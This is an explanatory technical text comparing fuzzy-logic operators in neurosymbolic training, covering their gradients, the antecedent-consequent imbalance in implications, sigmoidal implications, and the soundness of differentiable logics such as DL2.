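
Vehicle's users pick a fuzzy logic by name, and users of Logic Tensor Networks can replace the default operators. The choice affects which of a network's outputs change during training, and by how much. Calculus is enough to work out much of this effect, without training a network. Van Krieken and colleagues differentiated a large collection of operators from the fuzzy-logic literature, and most of the formulas below come from their analysis.

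Each slope below shows how a formula's truth degree changes with the truth degree of one of its parts. Training raises the truth degree of a part with a positive slope and lowers that of a part with a negative slope. A zero slope gives no information about which way to change the part.

### Conjunction and disjunction

Suppose a formula joins three statements with "and", and the network rates them true to degrees 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, which fall short of full truth by 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6. Besides the Gödel, Łukasiewicz and product t-norms, the table includes the Yager t-norm and the nilpotent minimum. The Yager t-norm is max(0, 1 − (Σ (1 − x_i)^p)^(1/p)), which equals the Łukasiewicz t-norm at p = 1 and approaches the Gödel t-norm as p grows. The nilpotent minimum equals the ordinary minimum if the two smallest degrees add up to more than 1, and equals 0 otherwise.

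| T-norm | Slope for part i | Value | Slopes in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 1 for the smallest part, 0 for the others | 0.4 | (0, 0, 1) |
| Łukasiewicz | 1 for every part if the sum exceeds n − 1, otherwise 0 | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |
| Product | the product of the other degrees | 0.216 | (0.24, 0.36, 0.54) |
| Yager, p = 2 | shortfall of i ÷ √(sum of squared shortfalls) if the root is below 1, otherwise 0 | 0.27 | (0.14, 0.55, 0.82) |
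| Nilpotent minimum | 1 for the smallest part if the two smallest add up to more than 1, otherwise 0 | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |

The Gödel slopes follow from the definition of a minimum. Slightly raising the 0.9 or the 0.6 leaves the minimum at 0.4, while slightly raising the 0.4 raises the minimum by the same amount. Van Krieken and colleagues call an operator "single-passing" if at most one of its inputs has a non-zero slope, and they prove that any combination of single-passing operators is also single-passing. A formula with a thousand parts, built only from minimum and maximum, therefore gives a training signal for only one part at a time, although the program has to evaluate all thousand to find that part.

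That one signal is strong, because its slope has size 1 however deeply the part is nested, but it can reverse suddenly. For example, in "(a or b) and (not a or c)" with a = 0.4, b = 0.2 and c = 0.1, the first bracket has degree 0.4 and the second 0.6, so training raises a. Once a passes 0.5, the second bracket is the smaller one, and training lowers a again. Training keeps a near 0.5 indefinitely, although a = 1 and c = 1 would make the formula fully true. When van Krieken and colleagues started from random values of a, b and c, gradient descent found a fully true assignment in 88.8% of cases.

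The Łukasiewicz conjunction has a different fault, which is that its gradient is often zero. The three truth degrees in the example add up to 1.9. The t-norm subtracts n − 1 = 2 and replaces the negative result with 0, so a small change to any degree leaves the output at 0. This becomes typical as n grows. If the n truth degrees are independent and uniform on [0,1], the gradient is non-zero with probability 1/n!.

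To see why, write z_i = 1 − x_i for the shortfalls, which are also uniform on [0,1]. The sum of the degrees exceeds n − 1 exactly when z_1 + … + z_n < 1. Let V_n(t) be the volume of the set of non-negative points whose n coordinates add up to less than t. For one coordinate, V_1(t) = t. If the last of n coordinates equals s, the others must add up to less than t − s, so

V_n(t) = ∫₀ᵗ V_{n−1}(t − s) ds = tⁿ/n!

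and V_n(1) = 1/n!. The same kind of calculation works for other t-norms. For the Yager t-norm with p = 2, the shortfalls must lie inside a ball of radius 1, and the answer is the part of that ball with no negative coordinates. For the nilpotent minimum the probability is 1/2^(n−1).

| Parts | Łukasiewicz | Yager, p = 2 | Nilpotent minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
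| 5 | 0.008 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.0000003 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

A network's outputs are neither independent nor uniform, so these figures are only a rough guide to real training. Whatever the distribution, though, the Łukasiewicz gradient is non-zero only if the average degree of truth of the n parts exceeds (n − 1)/n. With a hundred parts, the average must exceed 0.99 before the formula provides any training signal.

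Even short formulas can have a zero gradient under the Łukasiewicz operators. For "(a and b) or (not a and c)", every slope is zero if a + b < 1 and c < a, which is true of one in six random starting points. Using gradient ascent, Van Krieken and colleagues reached a fully true assignment from 83.5% of starting points, close to the calculated five in six. With the Gödel operators, gradient ascent on this formula always reaches one.

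The product slopes are almost never zero, and they are larger for the parts that are less true. But they all shrink when several parts are false. For two statements, each slope is 0.9 when both have degree 0.9, but only 0.1 when both have degree 0.1. The gradient is therefore weakest when the conjunction is furthest from true, which van Krieken and colleagues do not consider a sensible way to learn. This may matter little for short formulas. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) trained digit classifiers on the sums of pairs of digits, and the product gave higher accuracy (91.7%) than the Łukasiewicz (87.5%) or Gödel (82.9%) operators. They suggest that truth degrees rarely get close to zero when the rules are short and the supervision is rich.

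The Yager slopes do not have this weakness because they grow with a part's own shortfall, but they vanish on part of the domain. The nilpotent minimum also has a jump. In the example, the two smallest degrees add up to exactly 1, so the value is 0. A tiny rise in either would lift the value to about 0.4, which the slope does not reflect.

The slopes for "or" mirror those for "and". With the product "or" of two parts, the slope for each part is 1 minus the other part's value. In the earlier picture of a chair, the network rated an object 0.5 as a cushion and 0.1 as an armrest. For "cushion or armrest", the slope is 0.9 for the cushion rating and 0.5 for the armrest rating, so training mainly raises the likelier one. The Gödel "or" raises only the cushion rating, and the Łukasiewicz "or" raises both equally until they add up to 1.

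A rule can also require a conjunction to be false. Van Krieken (2024), in *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems*, mentions a network that rates a traffic light as both red and green. Suppose the ratings are 0.6 for red and 0.9 for green, and the rule is "not (red and green)". The Gödel operators lower only the red rating. The product operators lower red with slope 0.9 and green with slope 0.6. The Łukasiewicz operators lower both equally until they add up to 1, at which point the rule counts as fully satisfied. None of these slopes depends on the light's actual colour.

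### "For all" and "there exists" over many objects

A "for all" built from a t-norm has the same slopes as the corresponding "and", but n is much larger, which makes the differences between operators extreme. Suppose a rule has degree 0.9 for 999 objects and 0.1 for one other. The low degree reflects either a mistake by the network or a real exception to the rule.

| Aggregator | Slope, each typical object | Slope, odd object | Odd object's share of the total |
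|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| Łukasiewicz | 0 | 0 | – |
| Product | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ | 0.9% |
| Log-product | 1.11 | 10 | 0.9% |
| Generalised mean of errors, p = 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| Generalised mean of errors, p = 2 | 0.00096 | 0.0087 | 0.9% |
| Generalised mean of errors, p = 6 | 0.000005 | 0.32 | 98% |

The minimum passes a gradient only to the object that least satisfies the rule. If the rule is "all ravens are black" and that object is a raven painted red, every training step pushes the network away from a correct observation. A large exponent in the generalised mean has nearly the same effect.

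The product and its slopes are so small here that 32-bit arithmetic rounds them to 0, which is why programs add logarithms instead. This log-product aggregator, Σ log x_i, has slope 1/x_i for object i, whatever the degrees of the other objects. The product's slopes are these slopes multiplied by the product. For the degrees 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, the log-product slopes are 1.11, 1.67 and 2.5, and multiplying them by the product, 0.216, gives the 0.24, 0.36 and 0.54 found earlier. The two gradients therefore point in the same direction, but the log-product gradient does not shrink as the batch grows or as more objects break the rule.

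Most classifiers already use the log-product as their loss. If x_i is the probability of the correct label for image i, the log-product loss for the statement "every image has its correct label" is −Σ log x_i, which is the cross-entropy summed over the images. Adding a rule with this aggregator to an ordinary classifier in effect adds more terms of the same kind to its loss.

The slope 1/x_i grows without limit as x_i approaches zero, so an object that badly breaks the rule has a large influence. If x_i comes straight from a sigmoid, the slope with respect to the raw score is only 1 − x_i, which is at most 1. This bound does not always hold for compound formulas, because their truth degrees do not come straight from a sigmoid.

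The generalised mean of errors, which Logic Tensor Networks use for "for all", is closely related to the Yager t-norm. Van Krieken and colleagues obtain it by removing the cut-off at 0 and rescaling the result to fit [0,1]. If M is the generalised mean of the shortfalls, the slope for object i is

(1/n) · ((1 − x_i)/M)^(p−1).

If p is above 1, this slope is zero only for objects with no shortfall. At p = 2 the aggregator is 1 minus the root-mean-square error, a familiar regression loss. For the degrees 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 its slopes are 0.08, 0.32 and 0.48, in the same proportions as the Yager slopes. Removing the cut-off therefore keeps the gradient's direction and provides a gradient where the cut-off would have made it zero.

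"There exists" requires the opposite emphasis because one good example is enough. The maximum raises only the likeliest candidate. Badreddine and colleagues warn that this can make a predicate overfit one object and ignore others that also qualify, and that the outcome depends heavily on where training starts. In the product version, 1 − Π (1 − x_i), the slope for each candidate depends only on the values of the others, so all candidates are raised almost equally when all are unlikely. The generalised mean with p > 1 favours the likelier candidates without excluding the rest. At p = 1, "there exists" and "for all" are both plain averages, so training could not distinguish them.

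The quantifiers also combine well in formulas of the form "for all x there exists y", with the log-product for "for all" and the generalised mean for "there exists". The logarithm cancels the mean's root, so the slope for candidate i is x_i^(p−1) / Σ x_j^p. Badreddine and colleagues' LogMeanExp has the same slope with α in place of p.

### Which side of an implication moves

If the network rates a figure 0.8 as a pedestrian and 0.6 as a person, training can make the rule "pedestrian implies person" truer by raising the person rating or lowering the pedestrian rating. Raising the person rating corresponds to modus ponens, which infers "this is a person" from "this is a pedestrian". Lowering the pedestrian rating corresponds to modus tollens, which infers "this is not a pedestrian" from "this is not a person". The slopes of the implication operator determine how strongly training pushes each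 rating.

The product version of "not a, or c" is 1 − a + ac. Training on it raises the consequent c with slope a and lowers the antecedent a with slope 1 − c, so c is raised most strongly when a is near 1, and a is lowered most strongly when c is near 0. The residual product implication is c/a when a > c, so its slopes are 1/a for raising c and c/a² for lowering a. The table gives both slopes for several implications and three figures. Each cell lists the slope for raising "person" first, then the slope for lowering "pedestrian".

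| Implication | Pedestrian 0.8, person 0.6 | Pedestrian 0.05, person 0.1 | Pedestrian 0.1, person 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel, residual | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| Product, residual | 1.25 / 0.94 | 0 / 0 | 10 / 0 |
| Łukasiewicz (both constructions) | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 |
| Gödel, "not a, or c" | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| Product, "not a, or c" | 0.8 / 0.4 | 0.05 / 0.9 | 0.1 / 1 |

The last column could describe a lamp post, which the network rates 0.1 as a pedestrian and 0 as a person. The obvious correction is to lower the pedestrian rating, but the residual Gödel implication raises the person rating instead and never lowers an antecedent. The residual product implication also raises the person rating, with a slope of 10. This slope is largest when the antecedent is least likely, whereas modus ponens infers the consequent when the antecedent is true.

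Residual implications also give no signal when a ≤ c, which is half of all possible pairs. The implication counts as fully true there, so logically nothing needs correcting. But this also means the rule cannot help with a figure rated 0.499 for pedestrian and 0.5 for person, even though the network is very uncertain about it. For residual Yager implications with p > 1, the slopes also grow without limit as a approaches c from above. At p = 2 and c = 0.6, the slope for raising c is about 4.5 when a is 0.61 and about 14 when a is 0.601. The gradient is therefore largest just before the violation disappears, which makes training unstable.

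Whenever a > c, the Łukasiewicz implication pushes the antecedent a down and the consequent c up with equal strength. Van Krieken and colleagues call this "distrust" because it treats both of the network's ratings as wrong.

The product version of "not a, or c" has neither dead regions nor unlimited slopes, but it can still lead to odd results. If training could adjust the two degrees freely in small steps, c would rise at rate a while a fell at rate 1 − c, so a² − (1 − c)² would stay constant. Van Krieken and colleagues consider an object rated 0.6 as a raven and 0.5 as black. The constant is 0.36 − 0.25 = 0.11, so c reaches 1 when a has fallen to √0.11, or about 0.33. The object ends up rated as fully black because it was first rated as probably a raven, but by then it is rated as probably not a raven.

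### The raven problem

When a network reports a white raven, the object may be a black raven whose colour the network got wrong, a white object that is not a raven, a black object that is not a raven, or a real exception. We can't tell which from the ratings alone, but the world contains far more non-black objects that are not ravens than it does ravens. The most likely explanation is therefore that the network has mistaken some other white object for a raven, and the right correction is to lower the antecedent, which is the rating for "raven".

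Van Krieken and colleagues connect this to a puzzle about evidence that Carl Hempel discussed in 1945. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a raven". If observing an instance of a statement supports it, then a green apple supports the claim about ravens. Truth degrees raise a similar problem. Suppose one network classifies a thousand objects as black ravens and one as a white raven, and another classifies a thousand as green apples and one as a white raven. An implication equals 1 whether both sides are fully true or both are fully false, so the rule has the same truth degree for both networks, even though the first network's classifications are much stronger evidence for it.

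The imbalance affects training because satisfied instances can still have large slopes. At a = 0 and c = 0, the product version of "not a, or c" is fully true, but its slope for lowering a is 1. The same is true of every implication of the "not a, or c" kind that has a defined slope there. For example, a batch might contain 10 pedestrians, 90 people who are not pedestrians and 900 objects that are neither, all correctly rated at 0 or 1. With a plain average as "for all", the 10 pedestrians contribute a total slope of 10/1,000 towards raising the consequent, "person", and the 900 other objects contribute 900/1,000 towards lowering the antecedent, "pedestrian". The second slope is ninety times the first, even though the network makes no mistakes. Since the network uses the same weights for every object, a general push to lower "pedestrian" may lower it for pedestrians too.

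Training should lower antecedents as well as raise consequents. Van Krieken and colleagues use the rule that if two handwritten digits x and y are both zeros, then they show the same digit. If all ten digits are equally common, the antecedent is false for 99 pairs in 100, and the consequent is true for only about 10. Lowering the antecedent regardless of the images is therefore right 99% of the time, while raising the consequent is right about 10% of the time. The residual Gödel implication only raises the consequent, and it did worst of all the implications in their experiments. They argue that researchers should embrace modus tollens rather than suppress it.

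That advice depends on how common the antecedent is among the objects the rule applies to. Takemura and Inoue removed all labels for the digit 6 and instead gave their networks the rule that if an image looks like a 9 when turned upside down, it is a 6. They applied the rule to unlabelled images of sixes, so the antecedent should always have been true. But a network can also satisfy the rule by never classifying a rotated image as a 9. This happened with Logic Tensor Networks, where the trained network classified 99.6% of the rotated sixes as something other than 9 and recognised only 7.8% of the upright ones. Takemura and Inoue found the same pattern in several other systems, including some that do not use fuzzy logic. Their own system, which uses the Łukasiewicz conjunction, recognised 92.3% of the sixes, so one cannot predict the outcome from the t-norm alone.

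### Reducing the signal from satisfied instances

An aggregator that gives little weight to instances that already satisfy the rule can lessen the imbalance. The log-product divides each slope of an implication by the implication's truth degree, which is about 1 for a satisfied instance, so the unwanted signal remains. The root-mean-square aggregator multiplies each slope by the instance's shortfall, which is close to 0 for a satisfied instance.

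Another way is to change the implication. Van Krieken and colleagues introduced sigmoidal implications, which pass the value of an ordinary implication I through an S-shaped curve. In the usual version, with the curve centred on ½,

σ_I(a, c) = [ (1 + e^(s/2)) · σ( s · (I(a, c) − ½) ) − 1 ] / (e^(s/2) − 1).

Here σ is the sigmoid function, and s > 0 sets the curve's steepness. The other constants stretch the curve so that 0 still maps to 0 and 1 to 1. By the chain rule, each slope of I is multiplied by the slope of the curve. For s = 9, this factor is about 2.3 when I is ½ but only 0.1 when I is 0 or 1. The curve therefore reduces the influence of instances that clearly satisfy the rule and increases that of doubtful ones. As s approaches 0, the curve straightens and the function approaches the original implication.

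The next table applies both remedies to the four objects from the pedestrian example. All columns use the product version of "not a, or c", and the last column adds the sigmoidal curve. As before, each cell gives the slope for raising "person" and then for lowering "pedestrian".

| Object (pedestrian, person) | Log-product | Root-mean-square | Log-product, sigmoidal (s = 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.90, 0.95) | 0.94 / 0.05 | 0.05 / 0.003 | 0.13 / 0.01 |
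| B (0.80, 0.60) | 1.18 / 0.59 | 0.34 / 0.17 | 1.21 / 0.60 |
| C (0.30, 0.40) | 0.37 / 0.73 | 0.07 / 0.14 | 0.15 / 0.29 |
| D (0.05, 0.10) | 0.05 / 0.94 | 0.003 / 0.05 | 0.01 / 0.13 |

Among the pedestrian ratings, the plain log-product pushes hardest on that of D, an object the network has already rejected as a pedestrian. Either remedy pushes hardest on that of B, which breaks the rule most. The overall size of the root-mean-square slopes matters less, because an engineer can compensate by giving the logical loss more weight.

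These slopes are with respect to truth degrees. If the pedestrian predicate ends in a sigmoid, the slope with respect to its raw score contains a further factor a(1 − a), which is 0.16 for B and 0.0475 for D. This factor reduces the influence of confident negatives, but if a batch contains a hundred objects like D for every one like B, the D objects together still have nearly fifty times as much effect on the raw pedestrian scores as B. The sigmoidal implication reduces this ratio to about seven to one.

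A sigmoidal implication is fully true or fully false in exactly the same cases as the original, and it ranks all other cases in the same order. If the original gives a rule and its contrapositive the same degree of truth, so does the sigmoidal version. But it does not remove the zero slopes of a residual implication, because its slope is a multiple of the original's. Also, "true implies c" no longer always has the same degree of truth as c.

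### Equivalent formulas and mixed operators

"Every pedestrian is a person" and "whatever is not a person is not a pedestrian" are equivalent in classical logic, but with the residual Gödel implication they train the network differently. Object B is rated 0.8 for "pedestrian" and 0.6 for "person". The first sentence then has degree 0.6, and its gradient only pushes "person" up. The second has degree 0.2, and its gradient only pushes "pedestrian" down. The "not a, or c" implications avoid this difference because they give both sentences the same value and slopes.

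Van Krieken and colleagues regard the preservation of equivalences as the main benefit of deriving all the operators from one t-norm, but an example from their appendix shows that not all equivalences are preserved. The formula "P and not (P and Q)" is equivalent to "P and not Q". If P has degree p and Q has degree q, product operators give the first formula degree p(1 − pq) and the second p(1 − q). When p = 0.9 and q = 0.8, these degrees are 0.252 and 0.18. The slopes with respect to p have opposite signs, with 1 − 2pq = −0.44 for the first formula and 1 − q = 0.2 for the second. Both formulas can be true only if P is true, yet training on the first one initially lowers p.

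The problem arises because P occurs twice and multiplication treats the two occurrences as independent, which they are not. Semantic Loss, a probabilistic method, avoids this by adding up the probabilities of all true-or-false assignments that satisfy the formula. Equivalent formulas then always have the same loss, but the number of assignments grows exponentially with the number of basic statements. If each basic statement occurs only once, Semantic Loss equals the product loss with the log-product as "for all". The pedestrian rule meets this condition, so Semantic Loss has the same imbalance between antecedent and consequent.

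Deriving all the operators from one t-norm also means using the same function for "and", which usually joins a few statements, and "for all", which may cover thousands of objects. The Yager t-norm with p = 2 has a nonzero gradient for 79% of random pairs, which may be good enough for "and", but it has one for almost no batch of a hundred objects. The product works well as an "or" but poorly as an "and" between two unlikely statements, and it works as a "for all" only after taking logarithms. For "there exists", the generalised mean distinguishes between candidates in a way that the product does not.

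Van Krieken and colleagues therefore choose each operator for its slopes. In most of their experiments on single operators, they fixed the others to the log-product for "for all", the generalised mean for "there exists", the Yager operators for "and" and "or", and the sigmoidal product implication. Mixtures of this kind gave their most accurate classifiers, although using the product for everything also worked acceptably. Badreddine and colleagues' logLTN also mixes operators, combining the product "and" with a smooth maximum for "or".

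Mixing operators makes more of the classical equivalences fail, so the engineer has to choose how to write each formula as well as which operators to use. Rewriting a rule to make it more readable, or letting a compiler simplify it, can change what the network learns.

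## When a truth degree agrees with the true-or-false property

The choice of operators also affects whether a formula counts as true. To get a yes-or-no answer from a truth degree, an engineer needs a cut-off, and the obvious one is 0.5. The engineer can use it to round each basic statement to true or false and then apply ordinary logic, which gives the crisp reading of the formula, or can apply the fuzzy connectives first and compare only the final degree with 0.5. These two procedures often give different answers.

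### "And", "or" and "not"

| Formula | Crisp reading | Gödel | Product | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two conjuncts at 0.7 | true | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.4 |
| Ten conjuncts at 0.9 | true | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0 |
| "a or b", both at 0.3 | false | 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.6 |
| "a and not a", with a = 0.5 | false | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

In the first two rows, the product and Łukasiewicz conjunctions fall below 0.5 although every conjunct is above it. A plain conjunction can only go wrong in this direction. A t-norm is monotone and has 1 as its neutral element, so T(a, b) ≤ T(a, 1) = a. The conjunction's degree therefore never exceeds that of any conjunct, and if it is above 0.5, every conjunct is too.

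The dual "or" has the opposite fault, because its degree is never lower than the highest degree among its parts. With the product operators, ten alternatives at 0.4 each give a disjunction of degree 0.994, although each alternative rounds to false. The degree of a formula that contains both connectives can be too low or too high, so even a degree close to 1 does not guarantee that the formula's crisp reading is true.

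The Gödel operators avoid both faults. A minimum exceeds 0.5 exactly when both inputs do, a maximum exceeds 0.5 exactly when at least one input does, and 1 − a exceeds 0.5 exactly when a is below 0.5. By induction, any formula built from these three operators agrees with its true-or-false reading, as long as no basic statement has a degree of exactly 0.5. However, these operators pass a gradient to only one part of a formula at a time, so they provide a weak training signal.

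The last row shows what happens at exactly 0.5. The Gödel operators give the contradiction "a and not a" a degree of 0.5, the highest they can give it. A cut-off of "more than 0.5" rejects it, while "0.5 or more" accepts it. The product never gives a contradiction of this form more than 0.25, and the Łukasiewicz conjunction always gives it 0.

These figures use 1 − a for negation. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* pairs the Gödel and product logics with the stricter negation, which is 0 unless a is exactly 0. The contradiction then has degree 0 in all three logics, but the degrees of some other formulas move further from their classical values. For example, "a or not a" is always true in classical logic, but its Gödel degree is only 0.01 when a is 0.01.

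### Implication and "for all"

Suppose a network rates a figure 0.51 as a pedestrian and 0.49 as a person. After rounding, the figure is a pedestrian and not a person, so the rule "pedestrian implies person" is false. The implications give it these degrees:

| Implication | Degree |
|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz | 0.98 |
| Product, residual | 0.96 |
| Product, "not a, or c" (the Reichenbach implication) | 0.74 |
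| Gödel, residual | 0.49 |

The Łukasiewicz implication equals 1 minus the amount by which the consequent's rating falls below the antecedent's. That amount is 0.02 here, and the same gap would give the same result anywhere on the scale. If the network gave these ratings to every object in a dataset, the average logical loss would be only 0.02, but the crisp rule would be false for every object.

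The residual Gödel implication agrees with the crisp reading of the rule in this example, but not in all others. If an object is rated 0.3 as a pedestrian and 0.2 as a person, the implication has degree 0.2, although the crisp rule holds because the object isn't a pedestrian. The Gödel version of "not a, or c" gives 0.7 for these ratings and 0.49 for the first example, so it agrees with the crisp reading in both.

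"For all" raises the same problem on a larger scale. The next table compares two batches of 1,000 instances. In the first, one instance has degree 0 and the rest have degree 1, so the universal statement is false. In the second, every instance has degree 0.999, which rounds to true, so the universal statement is true.

| Aggregator | One of 1,000 fails | All at 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.999 | 0.999 |
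| Generalised mean of errors, p = 2 | 0.968 | 0.999 |
| Generalised mean of errors, p = 6 | 0.684 | 0.999 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0.999 |
| Product | 0 | 0.37 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0 | 0 |

The mean gives both batches the same degree, so no cut-off can separate them. The root-mean-square version (p = 2) gives them only slightly different degrees, and its degree drops below 0.5 only when more than 250 of the 1,000 instances fail. With exponent p, a single complete failure among n instances lowers the degree by (1/n)^(1/p). This reduction exceeds 0.5 only if p is greater than log₂ n, which is about 10 for a thousand instances and 20 for a million. The aggregator behaves almost like a minimum at such exponents.

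This tolerance is useful for a rule about ravens or smokers, where one exception in a thousand is unremarkable, but a single exception disproves a safety property. The product and Łukasiewicz aggregators detect the failure, but they also reject the second batch, which has nothing wrong with it.

### Averages over samples and worst cases over regions

Even a minimum over 1,000 points describes only those points, and every "for all" in Logic Tensor Networks likewise covers only the points it is evaluated on. *DeepSaDe* (2023) raises the same objection to penalties on training data in general, because removing every violation from the training set does not rule out violations elsewhere.

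Suppose a network violates robustness in one millionth of the cube around an image. The average violation over the cube is then tiny, and it tends to zero as the violating part shrinks, but the property is false as long as a single violating point remains. Ten thousand random points would have about a 99% chance of all missing that part. In many dimensions, even a wide region can have a negligible volume. A cube half as wide in each of 784 pixel directions has only 2⁻⁷⁸⁴ of the original's volume, or about 10⁻²³⁶. If every violation lay inside it, no feasible number of random samples would be likely to find one.

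In *Logic of Differentiable Logics*, Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2023) therefore interpret "for all" over a continuous domain as a worst case. They take the point where the formula is least true, integrate the formula's value over a small ball around that point, weighted by the probability density of the data, and let the ball shrink. As written, this integral goes to zero as the ball shrinks for any bounded density. They evidently intend the worst value, which requires dividing the integral by the ball's probability. They consider finite lists unsatisfactory because a loss should approximate the unknown distribution from which the data came.

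The definition by Ślusarz and colleagues covers the whole region, but nobody can compute it exactly for a realistic network. In their trial on handwritten digits, they used random sampling and left the search for the worst point to future work. Projected gradient descent can miss the worst point too, so the logical loss in training depends only on the points evaluated, whichever definition of "for all" is used.

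### What a classifier's truth degree means

Badreddine and colleagues describe the degree of a formula as the system's "degree of confidence" in its truth, and van Krieken and colleagues use a classifier's confidence values as the degrees of basic statements. Fuzzy logic is more often used to model vague concepts such as "tall", which can apply to a person to some extent. An object either is a pedestrian or isn't, so a pedestrian rating of 0.8 can't measure the extent to which it is one. We can conclude that 80% of objects with this rating are pedestrians only if the network is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches the observed frequencies. Without evidence of calibration, the rating is just a network output that some function has mapped into [0,1].

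If the ratings are calibrated probabilities, some of the disagreements in the first table are easy to explain. When two statements each have probability 0.7, the probability that both are true can be anything from 0.4 to 0.7, depending on how the statements are related. The Łukasiewicz conjunction gives the lowest value, the Gödel conjunction gives the highest, and the product gives the value for independent statements, 0.49. Similarly, if ten independent labels are each right with probability 0.9, the probability that all ten are right is about 0.35. Rounding each label before applying the connectives makes the conjunction true, because each label is probably right, while rounding the product makes it false, because at least one label is probably wrong.

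The scale of the raw scores is also a matter of choice. A sigmoid converts a raw score of about 0.85 into a degree of 0.7. Doubling all raw scores before applying the sigmoid raises that degree to about 0.84. Every degree stays on the same side of 0.5, so no individual decision changes. But the product of two such degrees rises from 0.49 to 0.71, and their Łukasiewicz conjunction rises from 0.4 to 0.69. Both verdicts therefore change from false to true, while the Gödel verdict stays the same.

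Comparisons between numbers depend even more on the scale, because someone has to choose how to map them into [0,1]. In an example from Ślusarz and colleagues, the false statement "5 ≤ 3" has a degree of 0.75. They divide the difference by the sum, which gives 2/8, and subtract the result from 1. Their table of definitions instead uses the hyperbolic tangent of the difference, which gives 1 − tanh 2, or about 0.04. With a cut-off of 0.5, the statement counts as true on the first scale and false on the second.

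Each map's degrees also change under transformations that should make no difference. Adding 100 to every logit leaves a classifier's probabilities unchanged, but it turns "5 ≤ 3" into "105 ≤ 103", to which division by the sum gives a degree of 0.99. The hyperbolic tangent is unaffected by such shifts but depends on the unit of measurement. If both numbers shrink by a factor of 100, it gives "0.05 ≤ 0.03" a degree of 0.98.

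### Soundness and completeness at the extreme values

If a map gives degree 1 to exactly those comparisons that hold, changing the scale cannot change which comparisons are fully true. This makes the top of the scale a more stable place to look for agreement than 0.5. Write ⟦φ⟧ for the value that a logic assigns to a formula φ, and ⟦true⟧ for its perfect value, which is 1 in fuzzy logics. Ślusarz and colleagues use these two definitions:

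- A logic is sound if ⟦φ⟧ = ⟦true⟧ implies that φ is true.
- A logic is complete if the truth of φ implies that ⟦φ⟧ = ⟦true⟧.

Their formulas can quantify over real numbers, and no general procedure decides whether such formulas are true. They therefore take "true" to mean provable in LJ, a standard system of rules for constructive logic. *Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2024) leaves out the quantifiers and compares each formula's truth degree with its Boolean value. Its definition of soundness also requires that a formula with the value for "false" be false.

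By these definitions, the Gödel and product logics are sound and the Łukasiewicz and Yager logics are not. For example, the statement "5 ≤ 3 or 5 ≤ 3" is false. If each half has a truth degree of 0.75, the Łukasiewicz "or" adds the degrees and caps the sum of 1.5 at 1, so the statement counts as fully true. The Yager "or" with p = 2 also reaches 1. The Gödel "or" gives 0.75 and the product "or" gives 0.94, so neither treats the statement as fully true.

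Ślusarz and colleagues attribute the Łukasiewicz failure to that logic's implication, which equals 1 whenever the antecedent's degree is no greater than the consequent's. For example, in "if not (5 ≤ 3), then 5 ≤ 3", the antecedent is true and the consequent is false, so the implication is false. But the antecedent has degree 0.25 and the consequent 0.75, so the implication has degree 1. The residual Gödel and product implications also give 1 here. The soundness results for these two logics therefore depend on defining "if a then c" as "not a, or c", as both groups do.

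None of the fuzzy logics is complete. "Not (5 ≤ 3)" is true, but because 5 ≤ 3 has degree 0.75, its negation gets 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. The stricter negation gives this true statement degree 0, or fully false, so soundness would fail at degree 0. Assigning degree 0 to every false comparison would solve the problem, but it would also turn each comparison back into a true-or-false value with no useful slope.

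Soundness at the top value can also hold vacuously. A sigmoid never reaches 1 in exact arithmetic. If every predicate ends in a sigmoid, no formula that joins predicates with the Gödel or product "and" and "or" can reach 1 either, so the guarantee never applies.

Affeldt and colleagues had a similar problem with the logic based on Signal Temporal Logic, because its perfect value is plus infinity and no comparison reaches it. They instead count every value of 0 or more as true. But negation flips the sign, so "3 = 3" and "not (3 = 3)" both have value 0 and both count as true. Their machine-checked soundness proof for this logic therefore covers only formulas without negation.

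### DL2's zero-loss theorem

Fischer and colleagues prove that DL2's loss for a constraint is 0 if and only if the constraint is satisfied, so DL2 is sound and complete at its perfect value. Changing the unit of measurement multiplies the losses of the comparisons by a positive number, so losses of 0 stay 0.

The theorem relies on DL2's rule of moving negations inward to the comparisons, and it requires the constant ξ, the penalty for a tie in a strict comparison, to be greater than 0. Otherwise "3 < 3" would have zero loss. The penalty can also give a smaller loss to a comparison that is further from being true. With ξ = 1, "3 < 3" has a loss of 1, while "3.01 < 3" has a loss of 0.01.

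Most importantly, the theorem applies to a formula evaluated at given inputs and weights. To extend it to "for all z in the region", Fischer and colleagues would have to find the worst z exactly, but projected gradient descent only approximates it, and the training set only approximates the distribution of inputs. A training loss of exactly zero therefore proves that the property holds at the points the search returned for the training examples, but not that it holds throughout any of the regions.

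Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026), in *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, object that a theorem about zero loss is of little use, because in practice the loss is never exactly zero. They add that such a theorem does not explain why lowering the loss should bring a network closer to satisfying the property.

The first complaint is too strong for some constraints. DL2's loss for "the rival scores no more than the true class" is exactly 0 as soon as the true class is ahead, which often happens on individual inputs. The complaint applies better to equality constraints. Fischer and colleagues mention a network that generates images of galaxies, where the total brightness of the output must equal that of the input. The loss is the absolute difference between two long sums, and training is unlikely to make it exactly 0.

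The second complaint is harder to answer, because a network with a lower average loss can be robust around fewer images. Suppose one network lets a rival class lead by 0.001 at the worst point around every image. Its average loss is 0.001, and it is robust around none of the images. Another network is robust around 99 images in 100, and a rival class leads by 1 at the worst point around the last one. Its average loss is 0.01, ten times as high.

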